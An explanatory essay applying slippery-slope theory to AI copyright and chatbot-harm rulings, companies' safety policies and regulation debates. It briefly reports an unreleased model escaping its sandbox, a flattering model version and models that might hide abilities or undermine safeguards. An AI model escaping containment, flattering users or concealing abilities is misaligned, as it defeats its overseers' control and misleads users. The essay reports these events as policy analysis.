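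Finally, a rule can grow because nobody contests the small steps. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* says the cause is often a lack of time. Judges on a panel can't debate every detail of a colleague's draft, and they must keep working with that colleague. If earlier courts imposed liability in four similar situations, a busy judge may assume that liability also covers everything in between, and question only a ruling that looks out of line. Scholars have little reason to write about a slight mistake. The judge who broadens the rule may sincerely say it was always that broad.

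### How a minority of four can win twice

Volokh describes a nine-member court with three blocs that would reject a direct move from rule 0 to rule B by 5 to 4, yet moves to rule A and then to B. The table applies his example to AI, using illustrative blocs of four, three and two. Under rule 0, companies need permission to train AI on copyrighted books. Rule A lets them train on books they have bought, and rule B also lets them train on pirated copies.

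| Bloc | View | 0 to A | A to B | 0 to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four justices | All training should be lawful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three justices | Training is fine, but only on books the company bought | Yes | No | No |
| Two justices | Training needs permission, but if the law excuses it, the source of the copy is irrelevant | No | Yes | No |
| **Result** | | **7 to 2** | **6 to 3** | **4 to 5** |

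The three justices in the middle could have prevented B by voting against A, which would then have failed by 5 to 4. B would also fail if the two justices who lost the first vote kept saying that A was wrong and should go no further. Judges, unlike voters, have a professional reason to apply rulings they voted against, so this kind of slippage may be more likely in a court than in an electorate. But some justices repeat the same dissent for decades.

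### When judges take a hint from legislators

Statutes can influence judges in cases that the statutes don't cover. *Moragne v. States Marine Lines* (1970), the wrongful-death case mentioned earlier, began when a dockworker died aboard a ship in Florida's waters. His widow sued, claiming the ship was unseaworthy. He could have sued on that ground if he had only been injured, but an 1886 ruling held that maritime law allowed no claim for a death. By 1970 every state allowed suits for wrongful death in some form, and Congress had allowed them for deaths on the high seas. None of these statutes covered the widow's claim. Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned that the many statutes had together established a general policy, which courts should weigh even in cases outside the statutes' terms. The Court abandoned the 1886 rule.

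The Court has since both limited and extended *Moragne*. In 1990 it refused to award damages for the lost companionship of a dead seaman because a related federal statute did not allow them. It did so out of respect for legislators, which was also why it had created the new right in *Moragne*. In 2001 it extended that right to deaths caused by negligence.

Supporters of a statute may not expect judges to use it this way. When Massachusetts considered a ban on discrimination against gay people in 1989, the *Boston Globe* denied in an editorial that the bill put the state on a slippery slope to gay marriage. In 2003 the state's highest court required the legislature to recognise same-sex marriage. According to Volokh, the court reasoned in part that the discrimination ban had weakened the state's claim to an interest in condemning homosexuality. Vermont's highest court relied even more heavily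 on earlier gay-rights statutes when it required civil unions.

An AI statute could have the same effect. Since January 2026, California has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. A judge in a state without such a law could cite California's law as evidence of what a careful company does. The judge could equally decline to impose the duty because the state's own legislature could have created it and has not.

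### Vivid cases and chains of analogies

Schauer's later paper *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* gives another reason to worry about early rulings. It challenges the traditional belief that judges make better rules when they have a real dispute in front of them. A rule made in one case will govern many others. If that case is unusual, its facts can distort the rule, and a judge who is concentrating on those facts may not notice. Oliver Wendell Holmes said that great cases and hard cases make bad law. Schauer suspects that ordinary ones can too, simply because the judge has to decide them.

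New technology makes this problem worse, because the first case to reach a judge may be the only one the judge has seen. But one terrible story can sway a legislature just as much, and judges who fear that a single case is distorting their view can write a narrow ruling.

Lawyers try to influence judges with imagined cases as well as real ones. Baker and Mezzetti (2020), in *Analogical Persuasion*, model a judge who knows that the activity in today's case should be legal and that the activity in a distant "danger case" should not. The judge also dislikes treating similar cases differently. An advocate can therefore introduce intermediate cases to make it harder to draw a line between the two.

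In an invented example, today's case is at 0 and the danger case is at 1. Drawing a line between two neighbouring cases carries a penalty for the judge of 10 × (1 − the distance between them). Wrongly forbidding today's activity carries a penalty of 7, and wrongly allowing the danger case carries a penalty of 20. The judge doesn't mind how the cases in between come out. With no analogies, the line carries no penalty. One analogy, halfway between the two cases, raises the penalty to 5, which is less than 7, so the judge still allows today's activity. With four evenly spaced analogies, neighbouring cases are only 0.2 apart and any line carries a penalty of 8, so the judge would rather forbid everything, at a penalty of 7. Adding more analogies pushes the penalty for a line towards 10, the penalty for treating two identical cases differently.

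The slippery slope argument in this model requires a judge who is uncertain or indifferent about the cases in the middle. It does not require the misreading that Schauer feared in 1985, because the judge is perfectly rational and forgets nothing. An opponent can often defeat the argument by citing a settled precedent almost identical to the current case. For example, a court that forbade same-sex marriage for fear of group marriage would have trouble explaining why it allowed interracial marriage. But Baker and Mezzetti also find that the opponent sometimes does better by staying silent, because each extra case gives the judge another distinction to justify.

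### Three rulings on training data

Most AI copyright cases in the United States depend on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The defendant has a stronger case if the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose.

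*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* concerned Ross, a start-up that built a search engine for lawyers. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each with a legal question and passages from court opinions, labelled by how well they answered the question. The writers took thousands of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters adds to opinions on its Westlaw service. In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas left the fair-use question for trial. That ruling did not bind him, and in February 2025, as the ABA Journal reported, he changed his mind and ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair.

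That June, two judges in northern California ruled for AI companies within two days of each other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude reproduced their books for users. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found the training highly transformative, but confined the ruling to thirteen authors and a record with no evidence of market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). He added that such training would be illegal in many circumstances.

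The three trial judges answered several questions differently.

| Question | *Ross* | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the training fair use? | No | Yes | Yes, on this record |
| Could the company use pirated copies? | Not at issue | Not to build a permanent library | Yes, if it downloaded them for training |
| Do lost fees for training licences count as harm? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it count if AI floods the market with rival works? | Not at issue | No | Yes, but the authors had no evidence |

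Alsup had compared the authors' complaint about competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more books. Chhabria called the comparison inapt, because a child can't produce countless competing works in moments. The judges disagreed over an analogy, much as Baker and Mezzetti would expect, and Chhabria didn't follow the earlier ruling on this point. The two judges did agree that training was transformative. But Chhabria ruled only two days after *Bartz*, and both judges were applying the same older precedents, so he would probably have reached that conclusion without *Bartz*.

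### What became of them

Ross appealed, and many people saw how much was at stake. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, from the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists 22 briefs from outsiders, including Disney, the record industry and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Small-change tolerance can hardly explain a step that attracts so much attention.

In April 2026, the Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled that a website's publication of building standards was probably fair use. The court then asked both sides in *Ross* what the ruling meant for their dispute, and each side said the ruling helped its own case (Xira, 2026). Ross also pointed the judges to a Justice Department statement about AI, which Thomson Reuters said did not help Ross (Law360, *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*).

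Ross lost *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* on September 29. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. The judge also noted that Ross's software was not generative, since it only returned passages from existing opinions.

Trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware must now follow this ruling, but those in California need not. Commentators dispute how far it reaches. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners and has an interest in a broad reading. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), by Authors Alliance, which had supported Ross, calls the decision a disservice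 to fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expected litigants in other AI cases to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

In *Raining on the parade of horribles*, Sternglantz calls a predicted slope a "faux slope" when the rule in the first case already excludes the feared case. A warning that *Bartz* would let companies build permanent libraries of pirated books would describe a faux slope, because Alsup ruled against that. The warning about *Ross* does not, because the Third Circuit observed that Ross's software was not generative but did not base its decision on that fact. Courts could still apply its reasoning about direct competition against a company whose chatbot competes with the works it learned from.

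*Kadrey* may reach an appeals court too. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that in June 2026 the thirteen authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, arguing that judges' rulings already diverged. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) reports that he has set the first trial over Meta's alleged book piracy, in a suit by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, for May 3, 2027. If Entrepreneur Media presents the evidence of market harm that the authors lacked and wins, the limits in *Kadrey* will have kept that ruling from extending to a later case.

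The next ruling on training may come from Judge Eumi Lee, also in northern California, who is hearing music publishers' 2023 suit against Anthropic over song lyrics. The two judges in California who had already considered the question "didn't fully agree" (The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics*, 2026), so Lee has no settled rule to extend. She heard arguments on October 21 but did not rule (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics*, 2026). At that hearing she seemed open to Anthropic's defence and said that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which outputs were at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Her difficulty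 was with the facts of Claude's outputs, which the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had not needed to examine closely.

### Chatbots, harm and speech

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known early ruling on harm from chatbots. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the company's chatbots, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed.

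Conway held that the app could be a product, so the company could be liable for a defective design. This covered only harm from the design, such as a failure to check users' ages, and not harm from the ideas the chatbot expressed. The company had also argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech. Conway was not prepared to accept this "at this stage", because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. The ruling left that question open, so someone who cites *Garcia* as holding that chatbot output is never speech is leaving out "at this stage", just as people leave out "falsely" from Holmes's remark about shouting fire.

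Schauer's concern applies here too. A child's death makes it easy to see why a chatbot company should be liable, but a rule made for that case would also govern adults who use chatbots to write essays or discuss politics. Conway avoided making such a rule by deciding only whether the claims could proceed.

Two days before *Garcia*, a state judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in another case about harmful words. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken this as fact, partly because of OpenAI's warnings, and that Walters had not shown negligence or any loss. The rulings don't conflict, since *Garcia* concerns the design of an app and Walters's case concerns a single false statement, but they show that early rulings on chatbots have not all favoured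 the people suing.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, and lawyers filed seven more suits against the company that November. Like *Garcia*, these suits allege defective design. *Garcia* may have encouraged them, but a California court doesn't have to follow a federal trial judge in Florida. It also has a closer model in a 2023 ruling by a federal judge in California, who let families sue social media companies over design features such as weak parental controls. If a California judge treats ChatGPT as a product, the social media cases could explain that decision as well as *Garcia* does. There would be stronger evidence of *Garcia*'s influence if a judge relied on it for a point that the social media rulings don't cover, such as whether a language model's words are speech.

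### Cases that end without a precedent

Anthropic settled *Bartz* in 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The deal covered past conduct and gave the company no licence for future training. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The fair use question in *Bartz* and the free speech question in *Garcia* never reached an appeals court, so no other judge has to follow either ruling.

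One case can still lead to another without setting a precedent. Music publishers learned from *Bartz* that Anthropic had downloaded pirated works, and they brought a second suit over more than 20,000 songs. *Bartz* provided the information that led to this suit, as in a cost-lowering slope. But Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed the publishers' claims in early November, though they may amend and refile them.

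None of the five rulings, *Ross*, *Bartz*, *Kadrey*, *Garcia* and *Walters*, clearly extended another. The Third Circuit's decision in *Ross* comes closest, but it upheld a ruling on the same facts. Judges have also departed from earlier rulings. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria openly disagreed with Judge Alsup's ruling in *Bartz*, and in *Ross*, Judge Bibas disagreed with his own earlier view. AI companies won *Kadrey*, *Walters* and the part of *Bartz* about training, but lost *Ross*, the part of *Bartz* about piracy and most of the first round in *Garcia*. The courts have therefore not consistently widened either permission for AI or liability for it. *Ross* is the most likely to be extended because it is the only one of the five that binds other courts.

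Settlements can also make the published rulings look kinder to AI companies than the law really is. Suppose a company faces a claim for $10 million, with 50 similar claims behind it. Losing the first would raise its chance of losing each of the others by ten percentage points, and winning would lower it by as much, so either result changes what it can expect to pay on the rest by $50 million. If the company has a 70% chance of losing, going to trial costs it on average

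0.7 × 10 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 50 = $27 million

so it would pay more than twice the value of the claim to avoid a ruling. If its chance of losing is only 30%, the same sum comes to −$17 million, and it should want a ruling. A company that reasons this way settles the cases it expects to lose and fights the ones it expects to win. *Bartz* roughly fits, although the risk of enormous damages would have been reason enough to settle. Anthropic paid to end the piracy claim, and Alsup's ruling that training was fair use remains available for other companies to cite.

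## Do models of legislatures fit companies' decisions about AI?

Companies take most of their steps in AI without asking judges, legislators or voters. Slippery slope theories describe people who vote on each step or have to justify it, so the theories may fit companies badly.

### Who decides

Volokh's street-camera example depends on a group of swing voters. A company has no such group, because a chief executive can approve a release that most employees dislike or cancel one they want. Authority can stay concentrated even when a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic, for example, states in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its application to sell shares, that its seven co-founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will generally choose most of the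 board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but that the trust will run the company once enough founders leave.

Investors can also put pressure on a company by refusing to buy shares, and rivals can do so by taking its customers, though neither can simply outvote its leaders. A company seldom has to explain its decisions, and it can reverse some of them much faster than a legislature can repeal a law. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But a company can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, or money it has spent on a data center.

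### Which mechanisms carry over

The lowered-cost mechanism fits companies best. A company that has built the monitoring for a small release can often extend it to more customers cheaply. Spending can also make it harder to stop, as in Rizzo and Whitman's healthcare example. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter and has committed to $895.4 billion of computing power, or about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's pace. Anthropic presumably made these commitments because it already expected to sell far more AI, but they also give it a stronger reason to do so.

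Political power works similarly in companies, but it comes from budgets and access to the chief executive instead of votes. A successful product pays for a larger team, which can then argue for the next product. People who object may also leave. If 30 of 100 researchers oppose a release and 20 of them resign, opponents fall from 30% of the staff to 12.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. But resignations can also alarm a company's leaders. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's Sam Altman raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers.

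Inattention is at least as likely in a fast-growing company as in a legislature. In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own research until afterwards. A week later, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it added that this had already happened.

Approval and equality influence a company's decisions mainly through outsiders. A hospital might infer that a model is safe because the company released it, while the engineers who tested the model don't need to rely on its release. If the hospital then asks for a more autonomous version, the company has a commercial reason to build one even if its view of the risks hasn't changed. A company can usually give a restricted model to one security firm and refuse another, but the refused firm's complaint matters if a legislator takes it up or the company fears losing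 business.

Precedent hardly applies to decisions within a company. If an employee points out that the company allowed something last time, a manager can reply that last time was a mistake. A written safety policy is the nearest equivalent, because the company has to change it openly or break it to do something different.

### A company that can simply stop

Volokh's table supports the view that a company with one decision-maker faces little risk from a slippery slope. Of the six ways to rank 0, A and B, only one leads a person to choose A over 0 and then B over A, and that person liked B best from the start. A company with a single, stable set of preferences would therefore never slide into B after wanting to avoid it.

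Rizzo and Whitman make a related distinction between processes that could affect Robinson Crusoe alone on his island and those that need several people. Of their four processes, only the one that works through precedent could affect Crusoe. He might go from accepting rest to accepting laziness because he reasons by analogy from his own earlier choices.

Companies can stop AI training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was keeping it. OpenAI has since described a pause in September, which may be the same one. The company doesn't need anyone's permission to pause or resume training.

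Models of legislatures can fit a company because the people in it disagree. Suppose three executives decide by majority vote on a limited release (A) and a wide one (B). The head of research prefers B, then A, then no release. The head of safety prefers A, then no release, then B. The head of finance would rather release nothing, but thinks that if the company has paid for a release, it should sell to everyone. Research and safety vote for A, and then research and finance vote to move from A to B. A direct move to B would have failed because safety and finance would have opposed it. A strong chief executive could prevent this, but the next one may have different preferences.

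An industry is even less like a single actor. Suppose each of five companies has a 20% chance of releasing a dangerous model this year. If the five were a legislature and needed three votes to approve a release, the chance of approval would be about 6%. Since any company can act alone, the chance of at least one release is about 67%. These figures assume that the companies decide independently, but each company also watches what the others do.

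### How the safety policies changed

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In each, the company lists dangerous abilities that a model might acquire and describes the safeguards it would then use. The table shows the main later changes to these policies.

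| Date | Company | Tightened | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Full assessments every six months instead of three |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Recommended a level of security for each threshold | Made its own safeguards partly dependent on other developers' |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for help with state weapons programmes | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
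| April 2025 | OpenAI | Began studying whether models could hide abilities or undermine safeguards | Stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, and added a competitor clause |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from a security standard |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation, and reviews of some internal uses | |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Dropped its promise to pause regardless of what rivals do |
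| April 2026 | Anthropic | Let its trust demand outside review | |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Must disclose when it redacts a risk report | Narrowed the AI-research threshold, and let fewer staff see unredacted reports |

These changes go in different directions. For example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved opposite ways on persuasion within five months. Anthropic, though, has mostly strengthened its promises to publish information and has weakened its promises of restraint.

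Anthropic relaxed some of its rules just as they began to constrain it. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy allowed six months, because it thought rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it to a model. It reasoned that the misuse it feared would require many people to gain access to a model without safeguards, and that a few dishonest employees would do little to make that happen. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders had no vote on either change.

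The largest change concerned pausing AI development. In October 2024 Anthropic still promised that it "will not train or deploy models" without safeguards that kept risks acceptable (*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*). In February 2026 it separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and said of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead" (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The research organisation GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

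### Clauses about competitors

All three companies have reserved the right to do less if their rivals do less. In 2023 Anthropic allowed for this only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any case where another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. By February 2026, whether Anthropic had promised to delay at all depended partly on what its rivals did.

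In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and stay more protective than the rival. In February 2025 Google DeepMind had described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

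The three versions of Anthropic's exception look like a slippery slope, and Anthropic employees have used the earlier exceptions to defend the later change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who led the 2026 rewrite argues that the policy always warned of such revisions, but accepts that Anthropic let people think it was binding. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replies that the old policy seemed unconditional and that employees had described it that way.

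Rizzo and Whitman would expect an accepted exception to make a broader one easier to justify. But competition could have produced every step even without the earlier ones. The leader of the rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year, and would probably have done so even if the 2024 policy had no exception. Anthropic's internal discussions would be better evidence. If colleagues who opposed the change gave way because the exception already existed, then the exception helped bring about the rewrite.

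The clauses also connect one company's decisions to another's. If a careless developer releases a dangerous model, OpenAI may lower its safeguards to just above that developer's, and a third company may then cite OpenAI to justify lowering its own. Each could still refuse to lower its safeguards, but refusing would put it at a greater disadvantage.

### What happened when Anthropic met a threshold

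Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026 includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company can meet it with models that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. It can also do so by observing or expecting progress at twice the normal rate, if automation is plausibly a large part of the cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, if a normal year of better hardware and methods is worth a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at twice that rate is worth an 81-fold increase.

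On November 10, 2026, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its forecasts for later models and on how fast its work was advancing in general, not on what its current models had done. A day earlier, it had reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not seem to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the report concerned a single model, while the filing concerned the company's overall progress. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't publish enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check the determination. The evaluator METR had calculated that figures in Anthropic's August risk report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, just below the threshold.

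Meeting the threshold calls for ambitious security research, detailed logs of AI development, which AI systems search for threats, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour, and better testing of safeguards. It did not trigger a pause. Anthropic had already planned all these measures and had launched the security research by April. It must also publish its progress, subject to outside review. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

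In two situations, Anthropic would have to delay a model that crossed the threshold. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would have to wait until it could make a strong case that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost its lead. If every competitor with such a model had strong safeguards, Anthropic would have to match those safeguards first. Neither rule would apply if even one close competitor had weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it hasn't promised to pause in this one, where the pressure to continue is probably greatest.

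### Limits that companies agree on

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested that companies adopt limits together. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as hard as picking among eight equally likely words. Lower scores usually mean a more capable model.

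On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and could loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where that first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

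Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he doubted that perplexity alone could support a limit. Perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. Kaplan argued that a limit on perplexity would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning, so that a company could obey the limit while its models became more dangerous.

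Even with a good measure, each company would have to decide whether to trust the others. Suppose a company gains 10 by keeping to a limit if its rival does too, but loses 20 if the rival cheats. If it cheats, it gains 6 if the rival keeps to the limit and nothing if the rival also cheats. The company should then keep to the limit only if it is more than 83% sure that its rival will. If inspectors would catch a cheat early enough to cut the loss from 20 to 4, it need only be more than 50% sure. But if cheating on an honest rival gained it 12, trust would not be enough, and someone would have to punish cheats.

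An agreement can therefore hold where one company's promise would not, because it gives each company a reason to expect restraint from the others. Broken promises weaken that expectation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that after the February rewrite some observers stopped believing any AI company's safety commitments. The recent exchange may have strengthened the expectation a little, since OpenAI published figures that could help its rivals and Anthropic responded by publishing its own 12 days later.

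But companies have signed joint promises before. Open Philanthropy recounts that 16 of them made a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, but each company chose its own thresholds and nobody could penalise a company that changed them. Anthropic signed, and less than two years later it dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. OpenAI's proposal would improve on the Seoul commitments by setting the same limits for every company, but it still has no inspector or penalty. Governments could supply both, which would turn the companies' agreement into regulation.

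## Slippery-slope arguments against AI safety regulation

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it won't stop at the first step. They may accept that a modest reporting duty (A) would do little harm by itself, but fear that it will lead to licensing, surveillance or control of speech (B). Many of these warnings date from the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The bill would have required a safety plan from any company that spent more than $100 million training a model. It would also have let the state sue a company that took too little care if its model then caused a catastrophe.

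### From paperwork to licensing

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House on AI, gave a detailed version of the argument in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*. SB 1047, as then drafted, would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive safety certifications from AI companies. Ball writes that "regulation does not spin out of control on day one", and asks what the division's staff would do if no catastrophe came. In his example, parents start using AI to teach their children at home, and the teachers' unions feel threatened. The unions complain to legislators, who turn to the division because it knows about AI and depends on them for its budget. Its staff recheck the certifications, decide that a company hasn't given enough assurance of safety, and demand its records or encourage a lawsuit. The legislators reward the division with more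 staff and wider powers.

The argument combines two of Volokh's mechanisms. A would make B easier by supplying staff, expertise and company documents, and it would create an agency that benefits from regulating more. Ball also identifies who would take the later steps and why. The weakest part of his argument is that B might happen without A, since a powerful union could ask legislators to restrict AI in schools even if the division didn't exist. The division would mainly let the restrictions come sooner, and perhaps without a vote.

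Ball also objected that the division could change the computing threshold for fine-tuned models (existing models that someone has trained further), and might set it low enough to cover almost every model used in education or law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee replied to critics that the bill created no licensing system, and that only new legislation could change the $100 million threshold. This was a good answer for original models but not for fine-tuned ones. Wiener's amendments later set a $10 million minimum for fine-tuned models and replaced the division with a board.

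The Dispatch's *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* (2024) reports that after California passed a privacy law in 2018, voters approved a second in 2020, and legislators made at least nine revisions and added many other data laws. But the revisions fixed problems with definitions. The same campaigner, Alastair Mactaggart, had also pushed for both main laws, so his agenda is as plausible an explanation for the second law as the passage of the first.

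### Surveillance and speech

In Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), Ball warned that SB 1047 would push developers to monitor users and be able to cut them off. Developers can't do this once people have downloaded a model, so he thought the bill could make it nearly impossible to release the most capable models openly. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute called the bill a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. These are objections to A itself, because the harm would not depend on any later decision.

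Oversight of computing power would lead to surveillance of the public only if it supplied something the surveillance needs, as a gun register supplies the addresses needed to confiscate guns. SB 1047 would have made operators of large computing clusters record who was buying enough power to train a covered model, and for what purpose. Those records could help a government find AI developers, but they would be little use for watching ordinary people. AI companies already hold people's conversations with chatbots, and the surveillance argument would be much stronger against a rule that made companies keep those conversations for investigators.

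The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that restricting even "egregiously terrible" content would start a slippery slope towards demands for more censorship (Gordon, 2023, *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*). Gordon reports that Andreessen thought this inevitable but gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far. Andreessen also accepted that platforms must restrict some speech, such as incitement to violence, so he was assuming that restrictions could stop somewhere.

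The later state safety laws give officials little direct power over speech. Illinois's law, for example, concerns disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An official who disliked a chatbot's political answers could still informally pressure a company that wanted to stay on good terms with its regulator. The US Constitution might stop this, although *Garcia* left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. If a company changed such answers after a request from the office that receives its safety reports, that would be evidence for the slope.

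### Judging a bill by its backers

Some opponents of SB 1047 objected to the people behind it. The newsletter From the New World called the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's co-sponsors, an "extremist organization". Some of the bill's supporters were linked to effective altruism (EA), a movement that worries about AI causing human extinction. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, dismissed a list of these supporters with the comment "EA just doing EA things" (Fortune, 2024).

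*In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, endorses the bill but grants that one argument for tech leaders' opposition made sense to him. They might see the bill as a stalking horse whose contents hardly mattered, because people worried about catastrophe would go on to "take a mile rather than an inch".

Volokh's ad hominem heuristic is a presumption against even modest proposals from people who want more radical ones. It fits slippery slopes driven by political momentum particularly well, because defeating the modest proposal can make its backers look weaker when they propose the more radical one.

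The backers' goals matter only if A helps achieve them. Suppose a reporting law would do 2 units of good and licensing would do 50 units of harm. If passing the reporting law would raise the chance of licensing from 10% to 16%, it would add 3 units of expected harm, so opposing it makes sense. If the backers are weak and passing it would raise the chance only from 1% to 2%, the added harm is half a unit and the law is worth having. If the chance of licensing is 80% either way, blocking the reporting law would not make licensing less likely. The heuristic is therefore most useful when a first victory would greatly strengthen the backers. It is less useful when they disagree about what should come next. SB 1047, for example, drew support from Elon Musk as well as from people who feared extinction.

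The heuristic also makes public debate less honest. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that people may think it rude to oppose a bill because of who supports it, and may be tempted to hide that reason. Amending the bill to meet their stated objections then won't win their votes. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener 2025), Wiener recalls that some people called a draft of SB 1047 reasonable and later opposed it. He also says that opponents described a much bigger bill than the real one, and that supporters exaggerated it too. The opponents may have been hiding their reasons, or they may have noticed problems only when they read the bill closely.

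Each side can also use the heuristic to avoid answering the other's arguments. The investment firm a16z, which Andreessen co-founded, argues that some safety advocates are really protecting established companies' market share. Aaronson noted that many of SB 1047's opponents had a financial stake in avoiding regulation. Even if either suspicion is right, it doesn't show whether SB 1047 was a good bill.

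### What Anthropic asked for next

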